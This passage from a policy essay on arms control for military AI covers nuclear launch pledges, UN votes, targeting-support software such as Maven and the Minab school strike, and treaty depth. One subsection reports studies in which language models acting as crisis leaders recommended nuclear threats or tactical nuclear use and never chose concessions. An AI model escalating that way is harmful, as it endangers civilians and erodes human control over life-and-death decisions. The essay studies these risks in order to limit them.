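| August 2022, repeated October 2025 | United States, Britain and France | "human control and involvement" for actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The decision and the steps around it |
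| November 2024 | United States and China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| September 2026 | China | "AI must be kept under human control" | AI in general |
| September 2026 | United States | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Nothing specific |

The joint Western commitment has survived a change of American government. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations for all three countries, repeated it nine months into Trump's second term. The commitment has lasted better than the summit declarations on military AI, which the United States stopped signing.

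Russia has made no equivalent promise about AI, although its 2024 nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. India's doctrine reserves the decision to retaliate with nuclear weapons for the civilian political leadership, and Pakistan's decision rests with a National Command Authority under the prime minister. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily make a public promise about how it would launch them.

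North Korea's position is the most worrying. A law it adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces, but requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not mention AI, and "automatically" may only mean that officers would carry out a plan without waiting for orders. North Korea may also have chosen the word mainly to deter attempts to kill Kim.

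### The General Assembly's attempt to generalise the pledge

In 2025 Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The First Committee approved it on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

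The nuclear resolution got less support, even though it asked for something several opponents had already promised. Every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against it (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*).

One reason is that the text covers much more than the launch decision. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell other governments how they carry out those policies. A state could leave every launch decision to humans and still not want to explain its command system to the General Assembly.

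The nuclear-armed states gave different reasons for their votes. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits enough, then immediately restated their own commitment. China abstained. Its delegate praised the resolution's principles but complained that it overemphasized the risks of military AI and touched on sensitive command systems, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting*, 2025). China also abstained on the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

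Russia raised more fundamental objections. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature" because states have no common definition of AI or human control. Without shared definitions, he argued, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. Russia also wanted nuclear-armed states to lead, and wanted AI discussed together with the rest of the nuclear balance. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea spoke about other nuclear resolutions at that meeting but not this one.

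These explanations concern the text's scope, its tone and who should discuss the subject, and none is an argument for letting a machine decide. This supports the view that the principle is easy to accept, but also shows that nuclear-armed states will resist other governments' attempts to turn it into obligations.

Some of the criticism came from states without nuclear weapons. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text does not take account of what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt complained that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back".

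Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution at least gives states a lasting place to discuss the subject. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Discussion continued at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that many participants insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear use, although most of the talks dealt with conventional war.

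The NPT Review Conference in spring 2026 was a better opportunity, because all five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises belong to it. The chair cut the draft outcome document down to the treaty's most basic principles, but the conference still ended in May without adopting one (Perry World House, 2026), so it produced no agreed language on AI. The 2022 conference had also failed, so the joint American, British and French paper never led to a text that the other parties accepted.

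The latest appeal came on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, who reject nuclear weapons altogether, called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

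### Why this limit should be easier than others

Perry World House suggests that AI agreements may have more potential in the nuclear field than elsewhere, and observes that governments have found automatic launch relatively easy to disavow. The argument for expecting agreement is that leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves, automation would add little military value, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and negotiators can state the limit in one sentence that mostly records what governments already do. If all this is true, a government loses almost nothing by promising that humans will decide.

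Leaders have strong reasons to keep control. A machine that can start a nuclear war takes away the most important decision a leader could face, and an autocrat who fears a coup has further reasons not to share that decision. But a leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war also wants retaliation to be certain, and personal control can't ensure that once the leader is dead. Perimeter and the North Korean law are both attempts to combine personal control with certain retaliation.

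Whether the claim about military value holds depends on a state's other options. Britain and France can rely on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so they can wait hours or days before deciding. A state with vulnerable missiles and one heavily targeted leader has less time. In 2019 the American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin also argued from time pressure, writing in War on the Rocks that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States needed an automated system of its own. The head of the Pentagon's AI centre, Jack Shanahan, strongly favoured military AI but said nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated.

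A state that fears a disarming strike should compare automating retaliation with delegating it to officers, not with having no back-up. Suppose it puts the yearly risk of such a strike at 1 in 1,000 with no back-up, 1 in 5,000 if officers can retaliate on their own, and 1 in 6,000 if a machine can, and that an accidental launch would be as bad as the strike. Compared with no back-up, automation is worth having if its yearly risk of causing an accidental launch is below 1 in 1,200. Compared with delegation, that risk must be below 1 in 30,000. Nobody could demonstrate that level of safety for a system that engineers can never test in a real nuclear war.

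These numbers are invented, and they omit the risk that an officer launches without permission. A ruler who distrusts the generals may consider that risk greater than the risk of machine error, and so might prefer to let a machine decide.

Current trends may strengthen the fears behind systems like Perimeter. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and Trump has announced a large missile defence called Golden Dome. Such a defence would work best against the few missiles left after an American first strike, so Russia and China could see it as support for such a strike. They can respond with more missiles and submarines instead of automation, as China's nuclear build-up suggests, but the pledge, which now requires little sacrifice, may come to require more.

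Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than have drones, which is clearly an advantage. Two of them can begin without the other seven if, as in the earlier launch game, each is safer with a human in charge. Still, the states that have promised least include Russia, which has Perimeter, and North Korea, which threatens automatic retaliation. A pledge among the United States, China, Britain and France would leave out the two countries where it would probably matter most.

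This wording could allow Perimeter. Russia could say that its leaders decide when they switch the system on, or that the bunker crew decides when it launches the command rockets. Humans control the decision on either reading. Stricter wording would require an authorised person to order each nuclear use after assessing the situation at the time. That would exclude a timer that launches by default, and it might exclude Perimeter, whose crew would know very little about the situation. Russia would also find it harder to accept.

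As far as outsiders can tell, the pledge matches existing policy in most nuclear-armed states. This makes it easier to agree on but limits what it can achieve.

### Can an unverifiable pledge do anything?

No nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its command bunkers, because the inspectors would learn how to disable them. Outsiders learned of Perimeter mainly from insiders after the Soviet Union collapsed. The American researcher Bruce Blair described it publicly in October 1993, almost nine years after it had entered service. Today, a similar system could probably stay secret for years.

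The lack of verification matters less when states have little wish to cheat, as the earlier inequality on detection showed. States also have some reason to reveal an automatic launch system, since it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret anyway, so that incentive is unreliable. An unverified promise does little to reassure the states that most fear a disarming strike.

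Governments could make the pledge more informative without admitting inspectors by stating how many people must act before a launch, whether any order can take effect unless someone cancels it, and whether software can send a valid launch code. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A government could lie, but specific false statements are riskier than vague ones because a defector or a leaked manual could expose them.

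The pledge has arguably changed little so far. No government has announced cancelling or dismantling a system because of it. The strongest evidence of some effect is that China did not agree to it readily. Press reports before a Biden–Xi meeting in November 2023 suggested that the two leaders would make a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but they made it only a year later. China may have been bargaining or may have disliked the American wording, and either would mean that it thought the statement worth withholding.

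The pledge may become more useful as AI improves, because some officers and contractors will probably propose automating more of the response to an attack. Opponents inside the government can then point to a public promise. American opponents can also cite a December 2024 law, in which Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A future government could reverse both the pledge and the law, but it would have to do so openly or break its word.

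The pledge may distract governments from the uses of AI they are actually adopting. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data. That statement is compatible with humans making the launch decision. But Kimball worries that faster analysis and planning could leave people with too little real control over what they approve, a problem that a ban on automatic launch does not address.

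### Keeping cyber operations away from nuclear command

A human decision is also less valuable if an intruder can alter the information behind it. Klare reports that experts, including former military officials, have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a mistaken launch. This risk is the reason to pair the pledge with a promise not to conduct cyber operations against nuclear command networks. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed such an agreement in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014).

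The two promises would support each other. Suppose Russian technicians find foreign code in a warning network during a crisis. The code may only be copying data, but the technicians can't be sure it won't blind the network an hour later. Their leaders might then want to launch while they still can. Every nuclear-armed state, including the one that planted the code, has an interest in preventing this.

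But the cyber promise does much worse on the tests of tractability. It is hard to define what it would cover because nuclear and conventional forces share many systems. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) points out that American early-warning satellites also help detect conventional missiles. A rival could therefore have ordinary military reasons to interfere with them in a conventional war. A promise that covered every shared satellite and cable would protect much of a state's conventional war effort, while one that covered only purely nuclear networks would require states to tell their rivals which networks those were.

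Governments would also give up more, because spying on a rival's command network may provide warning of an attack, and some planners hope cyber operations could stop enemy missiles before launch. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the United States had tried to sabotage North Korean missile tests in this way. An intelligence agency has little reason to admit that it can enter such networks, let alone give up that access. Violations would be hard to prove too, because the victim may never find the code or may blame the wrong country for it.

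Governments would give up less if they could still spy on nuclear networks but not sabotage them. But both begin with the same intrusion, and defenders cannot see what the intruder intends. The narrower idea from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, that only humans may start cyberattacks on nuclear networks, would be easier for governments to accept and could stop an AI agent from starting one on its own. It would be less help to technicians who discover an intruder's code during a crisis, since they would still have to guess what it was for.

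## AI that advises commanders

A government can promise that a human will decide on every attack while software determines what that person sees, which options are available and how long they have to choose. The pledges on nuclear launch mostly concern the final decision, and the GGE's characterization of autonomous weapons leaves out systems that recommend targets to a person. Suppose an officer has an hour to approve or reject forty recommended strikes, or ninety seconds for each. The screen shows a photograph, a location and a confidence score of 94%, but not the intercepted calls or old satellite images behind the score. This would satisfy most pledges on human control because the officer can refuse any strike, even though the officer has little time or information to judge the recommendations.

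### From sensor to approval

A conventional strike might start with a drone filming a walled compound. Image-recognition software labels the vehicles in the yard. Another program combines those labels with phone intercepts and an entry in a target database, and classifies the compound as a headquarters. A planning tool ranks it against other targets and proposes an aircraft and a bomb. An officer, often with a legal adviser, then approves the strike. Information about uncertainty tends to get lost between these steps. For example, the officer may see the label "headquarters" without learning that the image software gave one truck a 60% chance of being military.

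A nuclear warning goes through similar stages much faster. Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and software separates it from fires and reflected sunlight. Minutes later, radars can confirm the missiles' course. Officers tell the leader how confident they are that an attack is under way and present a few prepared options. AI could help at each stage without having any part in giving the launch order.

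| Stage | Conventional strike | Nuclear warning | What the person deciding may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Software labels objects in drone video | Software filters satellite data | What the software discarded |
| Assessment | A program combines video, intercepts and a database | A program combines satellite and radar data | That a record is old, or that two reports share a source |
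| Options | A ranked list of targets and weapons | A short list of responses | Choices that ranked low, such as waiting |
| Approval | An officer accepts or rejects the strike | A leader chooses a response | How much doubt the earlier stages removed |

Stanislav Petrov judged the Soviet missile alarm of 1983 to be false partly because the computer reported only five missiles. If software had shown him "attack, high confidence" instead of that number, he would not have had this reason to doubt the alarm.

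Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2022 Pentagon strategy that divides command into "sense", "make sense" and "act", and uses AI mainly in the middle stage, to organise and analyse information. One of the strategy's five priorities is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same system.

AI can also influence a decision without dedicated military software. Walker (2026, *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*) reported that a person had relied on false claims from an AI model when writing an intelligence analysis. A reader would have had no reason to think of that analysis as a machine's recommendation.

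### How people treat a machine's advice

People can trust a machine too readily, which is called automation bias, or reject good automated advice, which is called algorithm aversion. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, although the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to one scholarly account.

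That account comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which reports a rare experiment with future officers. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022.

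In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These rates cover all trials in those rounds, but the AI's advice was wrong in only about half of them. A regression restricted to the trials with wrong advice predicted that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of civilians' would follow it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates aversion to AI advice, because the trials seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, we would expect about 524 trials in total, close to the 516 in the study.

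*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier version of the experiment, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Its model predicted that people with the least background in AI would switch answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore be riskier than none, although these figures measure reliance on AI rather than error, because they include switches to the right answer.

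The cadets' results are an encouraging sign that training helps, though the study can't prove that training caused them. They may also understate the problem in a headquarters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. A system that is right 98% of the time gives its users little practice in catching mistakes, whereas the cadets' adviser was wrong half the time. The cadets could also see the correct answer in the picture, while an officer looking at a roof from above may have no way to tell what is under it.

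Poor decisions can result from the rules commanders set for using a system, as well as from individual bias. Early reports about Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters, described operators approving targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that the outcomes reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before operators saw any particular target.

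### Language models in crisis games

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also tested what AI models recommend in a crisis. It gave eight language models 151 expert-written scenarios and varied which country was making the decision. Each model answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Almost all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

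The answers also varied between runs. All five agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, since models often cited a country's own policies.

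*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in longer crises, with three models playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about asking such a model for options while missiles may be in the air.

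Earlier studies found similar tendencies. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. Five models each ran eight fictional countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All the models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, although violent actions were less common than peaceful ones. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with human national-security experts in a US–China crisis game that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their answers.

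These simulations show that a recommendation can depend on things a commander would not notice, such as the language used and the options available. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models in English and Japanese, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, often to propose a mix of the listed actions or to attach conditions.

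The simulations are much weaker evidence of what real commanders would do. Most of these models played leaders or chose from a menu of actions, while a real adviser would answer follow-up questions and a staff would argue about the answers. The benchmark has no human baseline, so we don't know whether experts would have threatened nuclear use less often. A military would also add its own instructions and data, which could make a model safer or more dangerous, and companies have since released newer models than the ones tested. None of these experiments tested whether someone who misidentifies a plane in seven seconds would still refuse to start a nuclear war, so we can't multiply a model's escalation rate by the cadets' error rate to estimate the danger.

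### Maven and the Minab school

The 2026 war on Iran provides evidence from combat, though much of it is secret. The Maven Smart System is an American command and intelligence platform, powered by the company Palantir, that uses image recognition and other software to find targets. Before the Iran war, an American corps used it to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with twenty people instead of more than two thousand.

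The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that they used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government has acknowledged also using Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes.

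On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the number at 175 or more. Turse also reported in March that a Pentagon report attributed the strike to an American missile and a "targeting error".

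The cause is less certain. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes the basic problem as the military's failure to adequately update its record after the site changed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If both accounts are right, Maven may have recommended a school as a target even though it correctly processed the data it had.

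People close to these systems have said little that settles the matter. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

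The Pentagon could resolve much of this. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Without those findings, outsiders can't distinguish between several explanations.

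| Possible failure | What an investigator with full access might find |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | The database still listed the building as military, and Maven displayed the entry correctly |
| Software | The data were adequate, but the software matched them to the wrong building or hid the age of the record |
| Review | The screen showed a warning, and nobody acted on it |
| Command | Leaders demanded targets faster than staff could check them |

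In all four cases, an outside observer would see only a missile hitting a school, and more than one of the four may have happened. Outdated records caused such errors long before AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and American databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. China found this explanation unconvincing, and the United States could not easily prove it.

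AI can still make unchecked assumptions a more common cause of civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing practice can speed up the error. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, said operators have very little time to check that targets are legitimate. An extra reviewer at Minab would not have helped if they had looked only at the same outdated record.

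### Why limits are harder to agree here

Decision-support systems do badly on most of the tests of tractability. Their military value is high, or at least commanders believe it is. Maven greatly reduces the staff an army needs for targeting, and Brad Cooper, the admiral in charge of the American campaign, said in March that AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. The experience in Iran may eventually reduce demand for such systems, but a general who expects to face a fast opponent is unlikely to give them up before the opponent does.

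A limit would also take away systems that armies already use and have trained with. Besides the United States and Israel, Ukraine uses software such as Delta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. A government would find it harder to remove software that its headquarters uses every day than to accept a ban on autonomous weapons it has not yet bought.

Checking compliance would be harder than for drones, because the only record of a recommendation is a file on a secret server. Inspectors who read that file would learn what the army knew about its enemy and how it had found out. Few governments would reveal that much to a rival, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give.

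There is also no clear definition of decision support, so a rule separate from the GGE's characterization would need its own boundary. A program that ranks buildings for attack clearly counts, but arguably so does one that translates intercepted calls or sorts photographs by date, because translation and sorting also affect which building an officer sees first.

Governments have at least made compatible statements. The Political Declaration and the GGE's elements both call on states to guard against automation bias, and the understanding that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting might also apply. But a government could satisfy all of these by running a training course and having a person approve the AI's advice, without requiring that person to review it carefully.

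As with malfunctioning weapons, the shared interest is stronger where nuclear forces are involved. Each side gains when the other checks its nuclear warnings properly, because a state that assesses an alarm carelessly could destroy both countries. By contrast, an army that reviews its conventional targets slowly mostly helps its enemy.

### Four narrower rules

One possible rule is a minimum review time for each target, which would require fewer staff than it first appears. Reviewing 1,000 targets for thirty minutes each takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. Planners can also review fixed sites such as buildings before a war begins. But a mobile missile launcher may move within minutes, so armies would want an exception for urgent targets, and commanders would be tempted to call most targets urgent. A reviewer can also leave a file open for half an hour without reading it.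 Requiring fresh evidence, such as a recent image and a search for nearby schools and hospitals, would help more. An army could adopt that rule for its own reasons, but a rival could not verify that the army was following it.

For nuclear weapons, even a short minimum review time limits strategy. A state that promised to wait fifteen minutes could not launch before a missile with a ten-minute flight time landed. Britain and France, which rely on submarines, could probably make that promise. The United States and Russia would have to give up some of their ability to launch on warning. That might make war less likely, but it is a much larger concession than a pledge that a human will decide.

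States would give up less under a requirement to keep warning sources independent. The United States already looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar. Suppose each gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same night about once in a million nights. But suppose the same AI software processes data from both, and a bad update makes it report an attack from both on one night in 10,000. False alarms from both sources at once would become about a hundred times as common, and the leader would still see two sources that agree.

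A useful rule would therefore require at least one route from sensor to officer that shares no software or data with the others. A government could announce this without revealing where its radars are or how well they work. The main drawback is delay, because radar detects a missile later than a satellite does, a problem Petrov also faced in 1983. Outsiders could not confirm that a state kept the promise, but breaking it would mostly endanger that state.

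States could also agree on how to test advisory systems. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question several times, shuffling the options, changing the country and checking whether the options leave out sensible answers. Repetition matters because a few runs can easily miss a dangerous recommendation. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time and five runs will miss it about a third of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

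Consistency is easier to test than good judgement, because experts disagree about the right answer in a crisis. It is not enough, though, because the most consistent model in the benchmark's escalation scenarios, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often. Armies should therefore test the software together with the people who will use it, including cases where the software is confidently wrong. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the claim is true, but a weak testing standard could make officers trust a bad system more. Governments could share test methods without revealing their results, as some researchers have proposed for autonomous weapons.

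Keeping records is probably the least burdensome of the four rules, since it doesn't slow an attack. A useful log would record the age and source of each piece of data, the software version, what appeared on the screen, including any warnings, and who approved the strike and how long they took. Investigators could use it to distinguish between the four explanations for Minab within days. Lewis thinks checking results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision, because an army that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

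Officers may object that such logs would expose them to prosecution, and intelligence agencies will want to protect their sources. Governments could therefore begin by promising only to keep the logs and seal them with a hash, as drone units could. They would probably also need a deadline for publishing at least a summary. The Pentagon has had its own records and witnesses for the Minab strike since March, but the public still doesn't know what the officer who approved it saw.

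## Whether easy agreements lead to harder ones

The military AI agreements that states are most likely to accept, such as incident channels and the pledge on nuclear launch, require them to change little. Supporters often defend these agreements as first steps towards stricter limits, while critics think governments sign them to avoid such limits. To judge who is right, we need to know how much an agreement demands of its signatories.

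### The depth of an agreement

In political science, a treaty's "depth" is the size of the change it demands in states' behaviour, compared with how they would act if there were no treaty (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*). If a country plans to own 10,000 autonomous drones, a treaty that caps them at 9,000 has a depth of 1,000 for that country. A cap of 12,000 has no depth, even though the country will comply with it perfectly.

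Downs and colleagues argued that states may keep most of their treaties because they choose to sign ones that are easy to keep. They were answering scholars who had found that states mostly comply even though nobody punishes violations. These scholars blamed most violations on unclear wording, limited resources or unexpected events, and recommended consultation and technical help instead of punishment. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so the board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched from Mahler to easier music by Haydn.

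Their model of a tariff agreement shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. A larger cut benefits both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to uphold a 5% cut, while even permanent retaliation can't uphold a cut of more than about 37%.

The history of arms control offers some support for the view that agreements are easier to keep when they demand little. The American–Soviet agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building, and its 1979 successor left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious and had the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000.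 Navies could count each other's ships but couldn't measure their tonnage, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

The argument's weakness is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. The INF Treaty, which abolished intermediate-range missiles, and the 1991 treaty that cut strategic ones both seem to have required large changes in what states would otherwise have done, yet neither provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system that would have kept those missiles was disappearing anyway. That is plausible for the 1991 treaty but less so for the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed four years before the Soviet collapse.

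### How deep are the AI pledges?

The estimates below are rough, because armies publish only some of their plans.

| Commitment | What states would probably do anyway | Depth today |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Keep the launch decision with their leaders | Close to zero |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | The Pentagon already had similar policies; some smaller armies had none | Close to zero for the United States, more for some others |
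| The GGE's elements, 2026 | Limit the time and area of attacks in some way, as American policy already does | Low until somebody adds numbers |
| Proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Several armies would probably develop or buy such weapons | High |

Perfect compliance with the nuclear statement would therefore be very weak evidence that states would keep a ban on targeting people. States would gain almost nothing by breaking the statement, whereas an army under attack by infantry could gain a great deal by breaking the ban.

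A shallow agreement can still be valuable, as Downs and colleagues say of the Washington–Moscow hotline. They object to treating the good record of shallow agreements as evidence about demanding ones, not to shallow agreements themselves.

Depth can also change after governments sign. If the country in the drone example later wants 30,000 drones, its cap of 12,000 will have a depth of 18,000. The nuclear pledge could also deepen if automatic retaliation became more attractive. A shallow pledge may thus be an easy way to secure a limit before anyone wants to cross it. But if the pledge deepened, the temptation to cheat would grow, and the pledge lacks the enforcement to counter it.

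### The case for small steps

Small agreements could make larger ones possible. Officials who meet every year learn whom to call and what the other side might accept. Once two governments have defined an AI incident, they can use the definition in a rule against causing one. An army that has spent ten years announcing its exercises may be less alarmed by inspectors.

Perry World House has started a project that it hopes will use concern about AI to revive cooperation on nuclear risks, now that the older treaties have lapsed. It also expects AI's commercial origins to help, because governments can cite published testing standards without exposing a classified programme.

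Cold War Europe is the most encouraging precedent. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included voluntary notice of large military exercises. Neutral states had pushed for the measures, and neither superpower was enthusiastic about them. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, traces the agreements from Helsinki to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which cut the number of tanks and other heavy weapons on the continent.

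| Agreement | Main requirement | Checking | East–West relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | 21 days' notice of exercises above 25,000 troops | Observers, if the host chose to invite them | Fairly good |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 42 days' notice of exercises above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Compulsory invitations to larger exercises; up to three inspections a year in each country, which it could not refuse | Recovering from a severe crisis |
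| CFE Treaty, 1990 | Equal ceilings for the two alliances, including 20,000 tanks each | Detailed data and many more inspections | Transformed by the fall of communist governments |

Each agreement was deeper than the one before and had stricter checks. Both the stepping-stone argument and Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern, but it doesn't show that one agreement caused the next.

### Did Helsinki and Stockholm lead to the CFE Treaty?

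In *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, the historian Hirofumi Kosaka makes a good case that the Stockholm talks mattered. In late 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of the other arms negotiations to protest new American missiles in Europe. According to Kosaka, this left Stockholm as the only East–West arms talks. When the conference opened in January 1984, the American and Soviet foreign ministers met there and agreed to resume the suspended talks on conventional forces. A Soviet expert said Moscow would not have agreed if the meeting had been purely bilateral.

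Stockholm also set a precedent for inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had for the first time accepted automatic foreign inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. The INF Treaty, with its much more intrusive inspections, followed 15 months later.

But a change in Moscow made inspections possible. Soviet delegates had opposed them at the same conference in 1984, and *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) places the Soviet concessions after Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985. Kosaka describes a Politburo meeting on 26 June 1986 at which Gorbachev backed inspections over the objections of the chief of the general staff. Around the same time, Britain and West Germany were drafting compromises that would have weakened the Western demand for inspections or replaced inspections with observers,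 so the negotiators might well have reached a shallower agreement on their own.

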